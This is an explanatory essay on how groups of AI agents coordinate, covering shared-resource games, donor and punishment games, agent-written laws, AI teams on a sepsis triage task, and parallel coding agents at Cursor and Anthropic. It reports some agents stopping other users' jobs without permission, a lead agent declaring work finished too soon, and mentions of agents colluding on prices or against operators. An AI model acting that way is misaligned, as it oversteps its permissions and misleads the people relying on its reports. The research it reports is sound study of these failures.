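Restraint is harder to establish than a convention because an agent gains by breaking the norm. Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they catch some, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The agents can catch a total of 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely.

Now suppose one agent takes 20 tons. The group has caught 60, and the remaining 40 grow to only 80. To refill the lake, the agents must leave 50 tons next month, so they can catch only 30, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy agent catches 26 tons instead of 20, but each of the others catches only 16, so the group loses 10 tons. If all five agents take 20 tons in the first month, they empty the lake, and each ends the year with 20 tons instead of the 120 it could have caught.

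In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation that includes a fishing lake, a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute. The agents chose their catches privately, saw what everyone had taken, and then talked. A run counted as a success if the resource lasted 12 months.

GPT-4o did best of the fifteen models, succeeding in 8 of 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4 Turbo with 6. Most of the others never succeeded, and several emptied the resource in the first month of every run, with an average catch of exactly 20.

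Talking to each other cut the agents' overuse of the resource by 21%. A hint about what would happen if everyone behaved the same way also helped. But the hint, as worded in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), included the largest sustainable catch, so some of the improvement may have come from the agents not having to calculate it themselves.

The norm sometimes broke down when a new agent joined. When Piatti and colleagues added an agent instructed to care only about its own profit, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, though, the other four agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

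These models are now very old, but *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), summarizing later experiments, reports that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably produce cooperation, and that capable models can fail even when they lose nothing by coordinating. That makes sense in the lake example, where an agent that reasons well will also notice the extra 6 tons.

### Giving to strangers

The fishing agents meet every month, so they can respond to one another directly. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studies agents that never meet the same partner twice and so must rely on reputation alone.

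Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round, half are donors and half are recipients, and each recipient gets double what its donor gives. The roles swap in the next round. A donor learns what the recipient gave in its last turn as a donor, what that recipient's partner had given before, and so on, up to three steps back.

If everyone always gave everything, the agents would finish the twelve rounds with an average of 30,720 units. The group's wealth would grow by half in the first round and double in each of the next eleven. If nobody gave anything, they would finish with the 10 they started with.

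After the last round of each generation, the six richest agents stay and six new ones replace the rest. The new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times for each of three models.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agents became much more generous in three of the five runs. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Five runs are far too few to locate a threshold, but they show that the same model under the same rules can end up with opposite norms.

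GPT-4o's groups became less generous in all five runs. One first-generation agent planned to open by donating 20%, while a tenth-generation agent planned to open with 6%. Several promising runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash later collapsed. When donors could see only one step back instead of three, cooperation weakened even with Claude, presumably because donors could no longer tell whether an agent had been mean or had been punishing a mean partner.

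Vallinder and Hughes add that people wouldn't want companies' agents to cooperate to fix prices. Agents can also coordinate against their operators' wishes.

### Punishment, and punishing those who don't punish

People often maintain a norm by punishing those who break it. Punishing takes effort, so everyone would prefer somebody else to do it. An agent that cooperates but never punishes is also free-riding, because it relies on others to enforce the norm.

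In a second version of the donor game, a donor could punish a recipient by spending some of its own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's groups ended up richer than in the first version, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. The threat alone may have caused the gain, but results varied so much between runs that it could also be luck. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

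In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played 15 rounds of a game. Each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's fund. The fund grew by 60% before the group's members shared it equally. If all seven agents were in the same group, a token put in was worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.23 to the agent that gave it. In the group with sanctions, a member could also spend a token either to give another member one token or to take three away.

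Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if all of them contributed everything, and 40 if none contributed anything. A free rider here is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free riders | Punishments per reward | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People, in an earlier study** | 18.3 | – | 1.66 | – |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
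| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| **o3-mini, medium reasoning** | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| **o3-mini, high reasoning** | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, while the models did the reverse. GPT-4o never punished and earned the most. o3-mini with high reasoning earned less than 40, so its agents would have been better off if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

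Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length tend to become free riders. This fits o1-mini well but fits o3-mini at the medium setting much less well, since agents at that setting always chose the group with sanctions and none were free riders. All of these were early reasoning models, and the result may be due more to how their developers trained them than to reasoning itself.

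A metanorm is a norm about enforcing norms, usually by punishing those who fail to punish violations. It can protect bad norms as well as good ones. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which LLM agents developed a metanorm. But when the prompt made the agents very bold and vengeful, nearly all of them cheated in two of the ten runs, and they punished those who punished cheating, whom they accused of disrupting order.

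### Agents that write their own laws

A group that can't maintain a norm might do better with an explicit rule. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents fishing a shared lake write laws as short computer programs. The software tested each proposed law on a copy of the lake and showed the agents its effects. If a majority voted for the law, the software applied it in every later round. Laws could limit catches, fine agents, move savings or expel a member.

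Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round to avoid starving. When the lake held 100 units, plenty for everyone, the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without starvation rose from 52.5% to 75%. This increase is encouraging but not conclusive, because it is no longer statistically significant after correction for Rehm's six comparisons.

Laws hardly helped when the lake shrank to 56 units. It could supply only 28 units a round, enough for four agents, so the group needed either savings or one fewer member. Only 2.5% of groups with laws survived without starvation, compared with none of the groups without them. The agents often proposed expelling someone, but across all the lakes they passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named the victim.

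To find out why, Rehm put several versions of one expulsion law to a vote. Approval was 8% when the preview immediately named the victim and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a future crisis.

Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the success rate in the small lake to 15%, an increase that could be chance. Someone still had to propose the right law early enough. Starting with a reserve of 100 units worked better, at 27.5%, because the agents could mostly share the reserve instead of expelling anyone. Letting the agents reason for longer also gave 27.5%, but every success involved a smaller group.

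### How much of this has emerged?

An obvious objection to these experiments is that the norms were already in the prompt or the training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raise this objection to the naming game in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. Researchers have written about that game for decades, so a model may recognise it and reproduce the known result.

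In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues argue that if the agents were following a script towards a fixed convention, committed minorities couldn't overturn it, and the bias towards certain names wouldn't differ so much between models. The second point seems stronger to me, because published work also describes committed minorities, so the agents could have copied that behaviour. In the standard naming game, however, equally good names win equally often, so the agents could not easily have copied a bias that appears only in the group and only with some models.

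Anagnou and Salge make the broader criticism that in all these games, the experimenter tells the agents what is at stake. The naming game's prompt includes the points for matching and an instruction to each player to maximise its total. Theory already predicts a convention under those payoffs, so the experiment shows that models can respond to incentives, but not which norms they would form without them.

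One proposal sets three tests for a norm in any group. First, behaviour must become more uniform. Second, the pattern must depend, now or in the past, on the agents' ability to reward or punish each other. Third, repeated runs must be able to settle on different outcomes. The naming game passes the first two tests. It passes the third only weakly because groups favour some words over others, and it fails that test in groups large enough to always choose the same word.

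Small changes in wording can also have large effects. In Rehm's votes, adding one sentence could raise the share of agents willing to expel themselves from 2.5% to 91%. Willingness that depends so heavily on one sentence is poor evidence that the group has a norm of self-sacrifice.

The objection refutes the idea that agents create norms out of nothing, but people don't do that either. Most drivers learned to take turns long before they started driving. Operators need to know whether the coordination will hold with a different prompt or a mixture of models, and there is little evidence on this. Nearly all the groups above consisted of copies of one model with an explicit score. A purchasing agent at work may be told only to "get a good deal", and may be dealing with another company's model.

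### One agent each, or one for everyone

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) came closer to ordinary use by giving each user a separate agent and having the agents share something that couldn't satisfy everyone. They compared this with a single "coordinator" agent that received all the users' requests and acted for all of them.

The tests covered 77 scenarios in four settings. In the first, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget for overnight jobs. In one scenario, they wanted to use 288 million tokens from a budget of 100 million. The other three settings were a software team with too little time to test and merge every change before a release, a fully booked clinic with urgent patients, and groups of people ordering food or booking trips together.

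The table shows results for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best possible outcome. Agents in the teams could message each other.

| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | One agent per user, with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 64% | 30% | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| **Software release** | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| **Clinic** | 84% | 71% | 95% |

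In the fourth setting, Paliskara and colleagues checked whether the final order met a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator met it about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed for different reasons. In the computing task, agents in larger groups tended to do nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 4 and 7 times a night. Opus 5 never did so. Teams usually completed a greater amount of valuable work on nights with such takeovers than on other nights in the same scenario.

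In the group orders, the agents committed too soon. In at least 94% of cases, someone sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent received it before committing in only 47% to 67% of cases. Messaging could even hurt performance. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents had a success rate of 81% when they couldn't message each other and relied on the shared calendar and patient notes, compared with 69.5% when they could.

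The remedies differed too. For the computing budget, an extra agent with no jobs of its own told the others what to prioritise. In the software release, a lead helped, but Opus 5's agents did about as well without one once they all knew the order of priority. At the clinic, every agent was given three instructions, including one to give urgent patients an appointment that day rather than an alternative. For group orders, giving one agent sole control of the checkout worked no better than trying again. A rule in the software that blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of Opus 5's failed orders, compared with 46% for trying again.

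In two of the four settings, an explicit rule that each agent applied on its own closed the gap without a central controller. The clinic comparison somewhat favors the teams, because the coordinator's 84% comes from runs without the extra instructions. A coordinator also has the advantage of seeing every user's information, which users may not want to share with it.

### When nobody is responsible for the whole

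Agents with a common goal can also fail to protect it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found across 12 tasks that teams of agents could behave less ethically than a single agent running the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause and tested remedies.

In their main task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000.

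The agents could not catch 27 of the 28 cases and also stay within a budget of $1,000. Catching that many costs at least $1,445 per patient, and $1,000 pays for treating only 14 people, half of those who are ill. A single agent had to face this choice. In the teams, a manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. All nine agents ran the same model.

The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents when both used Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team that is safe on one task will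 be safe on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a crowd to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. Those that did discover this were less likely to try to fix it if the fault lay outside their own part.

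The next table gives the estimated improvement over an ordinary team across all five models. The second column shows how much of that improvement remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Percentage points more sepsis cases caught | Total improvement | Left after accounting for testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| **Single agent** | 24.1 | 3.9 |
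| **Group chat** | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| **Safety lead** | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| **Safety document** | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| **Lead and document** | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system and permitted to change anybody's files. Most of its benefit came from the testing and fixing that other teams neglected. The safety document was a specification the manager wrote before dividing up the work. It didn't lead to more testing, but seems to have made each coder more cautious. The lead and the document together were the most reliable remedy on both tasks, while each alone helped unevenly.

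A group chat helped two of the models on the sepsis task, but its average improvement wasn't statistically significant and it was unreliable on the news task. Having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the whole system, which put them in much the same position as a crowd of bystanders, didn't close it either.

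The explanation is less certain than the table suggests. Another model judged from the transcripts who had tested and fixed what, and knowing how each run had ended may have biased its judgements. On the news task, diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The single agent is also a debatable standard, since the two goals conflict and a team that saves money is following one of them. Still, when weighing fatal cases against a budget, most hospitals would prefer the single agent's choice.

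## AI agents working in one codebase

On the sepsis task, each coder wrote one part of a program that had to run as a whole, so each relied on code that the others were still changing. A codebase, the set of files that make up a program, is therefore a shared environment, like a road junction. Two agents can edit the same lines, so that one edit overwrites the other. They can both do the same job without noticing. One can also change something that another's code relies on, and nobody may notice until the whole program runs.

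### How changes collide

Programmers usually keep shared code in a repository managed by Git, a program that records each saved change, or commit. Each agent works on its own copy and later merges it into the shared version. Git compares the two versions with their last common version. If only one side has changed a line, Git keeps that change. If both have changed it differently, Git reports a merge conflict, which someone has to resolve.

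Git compares text and doesn't run the code, so a merge can succeed and still break the program. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of one agent renaming a field while another writes code that uses the old name. If they work in different files, Git reports no conflict.

Giving each agent its own files doesn't prevent all conflicts, even among those Git can detect. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) reports 167 merge conflicts among 715 pairs of changes. In 79 of these conflicts, the lists of files edited for the two changes did not overlap. Each list starts from the version where work on that change began, but Git compares both sides with the last version they share, which can be older, so the merge can include other edits. A trial merge took about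 0.02 seconds, so it is better to run one than to guess from the file names.

### Locks and optimistic writes

Suppose a web shop's code sets a delivery fee in a single line. Agent A has to make delivery free for large orders, and agent B has to add a surcharge for deliveries to islands. Both start at the same time, and each needs ten minutes.

A lock is a marker that reserves a file or task for one agent at a time. If agent A locks the file, agent B waits ten minutes, then reads A's new line and adds the surcharge. The job takes 20 minutes, and neither agent repeats any work.

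Under optimistic concurrency, neither agent waits, but a write fails if the file has changed since the agent read it. Both agents read version 7. A finishes first and creates version 8, so the system rejects B's write. If B starts over, the job still takes 20 minutes and uses 30 minutes of agent time. With separate copies and a merge, both finish after ten minutes, but they have changed the same line, so someone must combine the two versions.

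Databases have long used locks and optimistic writes. Their operations last milliseconds, so waiting or starting again takes little time. An AI agent may reason for minutes, and it tends to read a lot before it changes anything, so it has more to lock and more of what it has read can go out of date.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the problems that arise when agents work without coordination. In one test, agent A had to find and repair several services in a computer cluster that were running a faulty version of their software. Agent B had to set up a trial copy of one service, using the same version as the original. Without coordination, A listed the services before the copy existed, and B read the version before A repaired it. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty version. Giving each agent a separate area to write in wouldn't have helped,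 because they hadn't changed any of the same things.

| Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent after the other** | 50.2 s | Correct |
| **No coordination** | 31.8 s | Wrong |
| **Locks** | 53.1 s | Correct, after a deadlock |
| **Optimistic writes** | 63.7 s | Correct, after B redid everything |
| **Notification** | 32.8 s | Correct |

The deadlock arose because the agents also locked what they had read. Each then tried to change something the other had locked, and the system had to cancel B's work. Under optimistic writes, A's repairs invalidated everything B had done, because B had read the whole cluster at the start.

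Lyu and colleagues propose notification. The system fixes an order between the agents in advance, lets both run, and tells an agent when something it has read changes. B learned that the version had changed and corrected that one setting. The method works only if actions that happen in the wrong order can be undone, so an agent must wait until the agents before it have finished before it sends an email or makes a payment.

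Across ten such tests, locks led to 0.81 deadlocks per run and were 4% faster than running one agent at a time. Optimistic writes were slower than running one agent at a time and used 83% more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Uncoordinated agents got the right result in 13% of runs. Notified agents got it in about 95% and were 1.4 times as fast as agents working in turn. The researchers designed the second task in each test to collide with the first, so locks and optimistic writes would do better where collisions are rare.

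### Cursor's agents, from locks to planners

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried several of these methods while its agents built a web browser from scratch. Wilson Lin describes the first designs in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026).

The agents began as equals and coordinated through a shared file. Each agent checked the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held it too long or failed to release it, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the locking worked, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting.

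Lin's team then switched to optimistic writes, which were simpler and more robust, but the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Small changes are less likely to conflict, and no agent was responsible for the browser as a whole, a weakness the sepsis teams also had.

Separate roles worked better. Planners explored the code and created tasks. Each worker carried out one task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue.

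Lin's February follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes further changes to the design. The team tried having one lead agent plan, assign, review and merge the work. It began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the project finished too soon. In the final design, a planner could hand part of its area to a subplanner, which could do the same. Each worker reported only to the planner that had set its task.

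*Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview about the browser, reports that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, with some 300 on each machine. Most commits caused no merge conflict, which Lin attributed to the way the planners divided the work. One agent needed a JavaScript engine that others were still writing, so it brought in an existing one until theirs was ready.

The planners centralised the division of work, but Lin's team removed two central checks. The first was an integrator agent that controlled the quality of every change before it went in, which left hundreds of workers queuing. The second was a rule that every commit be free of errors. Under that rule, a single typo could halt everyone's work, and many agents rushed to fix it and overwrote one another's repairs. Allowing a small, steady rate of errors kept the work moving, but the code then needed a clean-up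 before any release.

The evidence for planners so far comes from one company's trial and error. Lin didn't publish a measured comparison of the designs, and the team changed models along the way.

Later in 2026, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* reported a better test. Cursor asked both its older planner-and-worker system and a redesigned one to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, using the same models and time limit. After four hours, the new system passed 73% to 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11% to 77%.

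The old system had planners too, so planners alone hadn't solved the problem. With the model Grok 4.5, the system hit more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours, and 1,173 agents worked on its most contested file. Some planners had also built the same thing without knowing of each other, leaving three separate packages for the database query language SQL.

The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, but it also made far fewer commits. The old one had made 68,000 commits, at about 70 times the new one's pace. If the new system kept the same pace for all four hours, it made roughly 2,000 commits. Conflicts therefore fell from about one per commit to at most one for every two commits, a much smaller improvement than the drop in total conflicts.

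Planners in the new system had to settle shared design questions themselves and record the answers in common documents. When a file grew too large, the system blocked edits to it while another agent split it up, in effect a brief lock on one file. A neutral agent resolved merge conflicts. In January Lin had thought workers could handle these themselves, but he now found they tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own. Cursor made all these changes to the system together, so the test can't show how much each one contributed.

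### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Anthropic's experiment had no planner. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of Linux, but the programs it produces run slowly, and it relies on another compiler for one step on ordinary PCs.

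An agent locked a task by adding a small text file, named after the task, to the shared repository. This was an optimistic write, which Git rejected if the agent's copy of the repository was out of date. If two agents claimed the same task, the second had to fetch the latest version, where it found the other's claim and chose a different task. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its own, uploaded the result and removed its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini reports that the agents could handle them.

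This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could claim a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because that was a single huge task with no separate parts to claim. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have.

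Carlini split the task using GCC, a compiler that already builds Linux correctly. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its files correctly. If it didn't, the agent could compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again.

Suppose the kernel had 2,000 files and the new compiler got 20 of them wrong. If every agent compiled all 2,000 with it, they would all get the same broken kernel. If each agent instead compiles 100 randomly chosen files with it, it gets one bad file on average, and any other agent has a 1 in 20 chance of having that same file. An agent can then find a single bad file in about seven steps by halving the set of possible files each time. The random selections let identical agents act differently, as the different numbers did for the groups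 of nine agents dividing their requests. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with the new compiler, and finding those took further tests.

### Why the same idea worked once and failed once

Cursor's locks failed with 20 agents and Anthropic's worked with 16, so the number of agents can't explain much of the difference. The number may well matter in larger groups, but Carlini never tried his method with hundreds of agents. Neither company tested the other's design, and the explanations that follow are partly conjecture.

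What the agents locked probably mattered more. Cursor's agents had to lock the one file they all used to coordinate. If each agent holds such a lock for 40% of its working time, the team can do at most 2.5 agents' worth of work, however many agents it has. Twenty agents doing the work of two or three would be consistent with each holding the lock for between a third and a half of its working time. Carlini's agents locked separate tasks, so a lock delayed only agents trying to take the same task. Git also enforced these locks, while Cursor's agents could ignore theirs.

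The work was also easier to divide into separate pieces. Carlini's account is fairly good evidence for this, because the same agents with the same locks got stuck when the separate pieces ran out and recovered when GCC provided new ones. A browser also has separable parts, but someone has to find them, and Cursor's planners did that.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. A failing test gives an agent a clear task and shows when it is done, which may explain why his agents didn't limit themselves to small, safe changes the way Cursor's agents had. The tests were also a form of central direction, since one person decided what they would measure and all 16 agents worked to pass them. Even so, new features often broke old ones towards the end, and Carlini had to add an automatic check on new commits. Cursor found that demanding perfect commits brought its much larger team to a halt.

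The models also differed, and Carlini did not run a comparison team with a planner. His project shows that 16 agents could work without a planner, but they might have been faster with one.

### Comparing one agent with teams

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared team designs that had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, design and task set, including 180 on four task sets with full cost records. Independent agents worked alone, and the system joined their answers. Decentralised agents debated each other. Centralised teams had a coordinator that divided and checked the work, and hybrid teams had a coordinator and agents that could message each other directly.

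| | Success, all tasks | Success, fixing software bugs | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single agent** | 46.6% | 52.2% | 1.0 |
| **Independent** | 37.0% | 44.4% | 17.2 |
| **Decentralised** | 47.7% | 49.4% | 7.8 |
| **Centralised** | 46.3% | 50.6% | 4.4 |
| **Hybrid** | 45.2% | 51.1% | 5.1 |

The last column, error amplification, estimates from the agents' logs how much extra work coordination failures caused. The figure of 17 for independent teams doesn't mean they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. They failed 63% of the tasks and single agents failed 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. Once Kim and colleagues allowed for other differences between the designs, error amplification didn't significantly predict success.

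The type of task mattered far more than whether the agents had a coordinator or debated one another. On financial analysis, centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent, because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, they did 50% worse than a single agent, because making an object took a few steps in a fixed order and the team spent its budget dividing up work that one agent could do alone.

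Every team design did slightly worse than a single agent on software bugs. Each model tried only 20 bugs, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance. The most robust finding was that teams stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current models exceed 45% on many more types of task.

Newer models show the same pattern on larger jobs. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compares agents that build whole programs alone with agents that may delegate to subagents. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by 1 to 5 percentage points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8.

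Subagents helped more on hard tasks, partly because they led to more checking. On one database tool, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped after passing 47% of the tests, while a team reached 77%. The single agent reached 75% when one added sentence told it to try out the original program thoroughly before writing its own. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% alone, and subagents added 2 points. Checking against a working original, like GCC in Carlini's project, can therefore provide much of the benefit of extra agents.

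### Mixing central and local decisions

A team can also leave some decisions to a coordinator and others to its members. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested 15 settings along this range with the same five agents. At one end, a central agent planned, assigned and reviewed all the work. At the other, the agents chose for themselves whether to do a piece of work, split it or pass it on. In between, a coordinator split each question into parts and sent a set share of them to each of these two systems.

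The tasks were mathematics problems, exam questions and other reasoning puzzles. The agents had no shared files to overwrite, so the experiment tests how to divide decisions and can't show how well either system works under crowding. Exam questions appear twice in the table because the agents had practised on different material.

| Percentage correct | Central | Central, question split first | Best setting in between | Local |
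|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logic and language puzzles** | 22 | 75 | 89 | 95 |
| **Competition mathematics** | 62 | 60 | 67 | 48 |
| **Exam questions, practised on puzzles** | 66 | 82 | 86 | 84 |
| **Exam questions, practised on similar ones** | 71 | 84 | 85 | 64 |
| **Graduate-level questions** | 56 | 63 | 73 | 55 |
| **SMFR, another reasoning set** | 24 | 41 | 41 | 4 |

A setting in between beat both extremes in five of the six cases. The comparison favors the in-between settings, because the table reports the best of 13 after only two or three runs each. Peng and colleagues also warn that mixing may not be the cause, and the second column supports them. In that column, the question was split first, but practically every part still went to the central system. This produced most of the gain over the fully central setting on both sets of exam questions, and all of it on SMFR. The best setting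 for the graduate-level questions also sent practically every part to the central system, but in larger pieces, and the best setting for the first set of exam questions sent every part to the local system. Splitting the problem seems to have mattered more than mixing the two systems, as it did with the Linux kernel.

### Two agents with different requests

Large codebases often have several people requesting changes and no planner who sees all the requests. *CooperBench* (2026), an early test of two agents sharing such work, found success rates 30% lower on average than when one agent did both tasks.

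Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, looked for ways to close the gap. Some of their paired requests were contradictory, meaning their obvious solutions clashed in the same piece of code, although a combined solution existed. Others were complementary, so the two halves needed a common way to exchange data. The results below are for Claude Opus 4.8.

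| Both requests met | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent with both requests** | 62% | 86% |
| **Two agents, one after the other** | 54% | 77% |
| **In parallel, unaware of each other** | 16% | 57% |
| **In parallel, told that another agent exists** | 26% | 60% |
| **In parallel, able to send messages** | 20% | 63% |
| **The same, with each told the other's request** | 56% | 83% |

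Better merging wouldn't have made many more of the parallel runs succeed. The researchers tried three ways of combining the code, including a model trained to resolve conflicts, and counted a run as a success if any of them worked. In 58% of the contradictory failures, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no combined version passed both sets of tests.

Having the agents work in turn recovered most of the loss for about the same number of tokens. This effectively locks the whole repository, which is tolerable for two agents but would make a hundred wait in a queue. Letting the second agent see the history of the first agent's edits increased overwriting from 15% to 30% of hand-offs. Agents often mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own task and replaced them.

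Messages helped little because agents read them late or didn't act on them properly. In some runs, the agents agreed on a sound design, but each left the merging to the other. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* argues for planning ahead because warnings, too, often arrive after a fast agent has written the conflicting code. In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) are more hopeful about agents that can claim files and broadcast what they are doing. Two such agents gave up on fewer tasks than one did, but the study used only four main tasks.

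These failure rates come from tasks that researchers designed to cause conflicts. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) also tested 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Only one of 834 runs failed because the changes were combined, compared with 97% on tasks constructed around the same toolkit. Human review of the real changes may have already removed most of the conflicts, so the rate could be much higher among agents whose changes aren't reviewed.

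In the constructed tasks, a message describing the other agent's change rescued 82% of the runs. Messages helped far more here than they did for Mediratta and colleagues, probably because the change was already complete. An agent can adapt more easily to a finished change than to a plan that may still be revised.

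## A few fixed rules for agents with different owners

In most of the coding experiments, one team wrote the instructions for all the agents and could change them after a bad run. Nobody can do that for rival companies' cars on the same street, or for a buyer's AI agent dealing with a seller's. Such agents may still share a space if someone fixes a few rules in advance and each agent applies them itself, using its own judgement for everything else.

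### Social laws for robots

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) uses the example of a plan to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, which members of the department would program separately. No single programmer could plan for all the robots, or rewrite everything whenever somebody added one. If the robots dealt with conflicts only as they arose, they might have to negotiate at every step, or a central arbiter might be "deluged by pleas". Waymo's remote staff were overwhelmed in much the same way during the blackout thirty years later.

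Shoham and Tennenholtz's alternative was a social law, which bars some actions in some situations so that every agent can still reach its goals. If all robots keep to the right of a path, each loses the left side but will never meet another head-on. A law that banned all movement would also prevent collisions, but no robot could reach its goal. They call a law useful if an agent can always find a lawful plan that will get it from one important position to another, whatever the other agents lawfully do.

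They tested the idea on robots that move one square at a time around a grid, like carts in a warehouse. The simplest law makes every robot follow the same winding route through all the squares. The robots never collide, but one may have to tour the whole grid to reach the square behind it. A better law lays a network of one-way lanes over the grid. Robots must move right in the network's odd-numbered rows and left in its even ones, and down in odd columns and up in even ones. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and in a tie the robot in the column does. To reach a square between the lanes, a robot turns off into the block containing that square and follows a set procedure, which includes a long wait.

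| Law, on a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 squares | Number of robots | What a robot must sense | Time for a trip of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One winding route** | Fewer than 1,000 | Nothing | Up to about 1,000,000 |
| **One-way lanes** | Around 30 | Robots next to it | About 3,000, plus smaller delays |
| **A shared loop** | Fewer than 1,000 | Nothing | Up to about 4,000 |

Most of the extra time under the one-way law comes from the long wait, during which a robot can switch off to save energy. If robots can start again quickly after stopping, the designers can drop the wait, and trips take only slightly longer than on an empty grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz concluded that robots with good acceleration might be worth more than an elaborate communication system.

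The one-way law leaves robots free to choose their destinations and the order in which they visit them, but it works only if there are few robots for the size of the grid. For larger numbers, Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed the shared loop. Each robot chooses its own path across the grid in one direction, then returns along the edge with the others. A robot with several errands may need several laps, so it loses some of the freedom it had under the one-way law.

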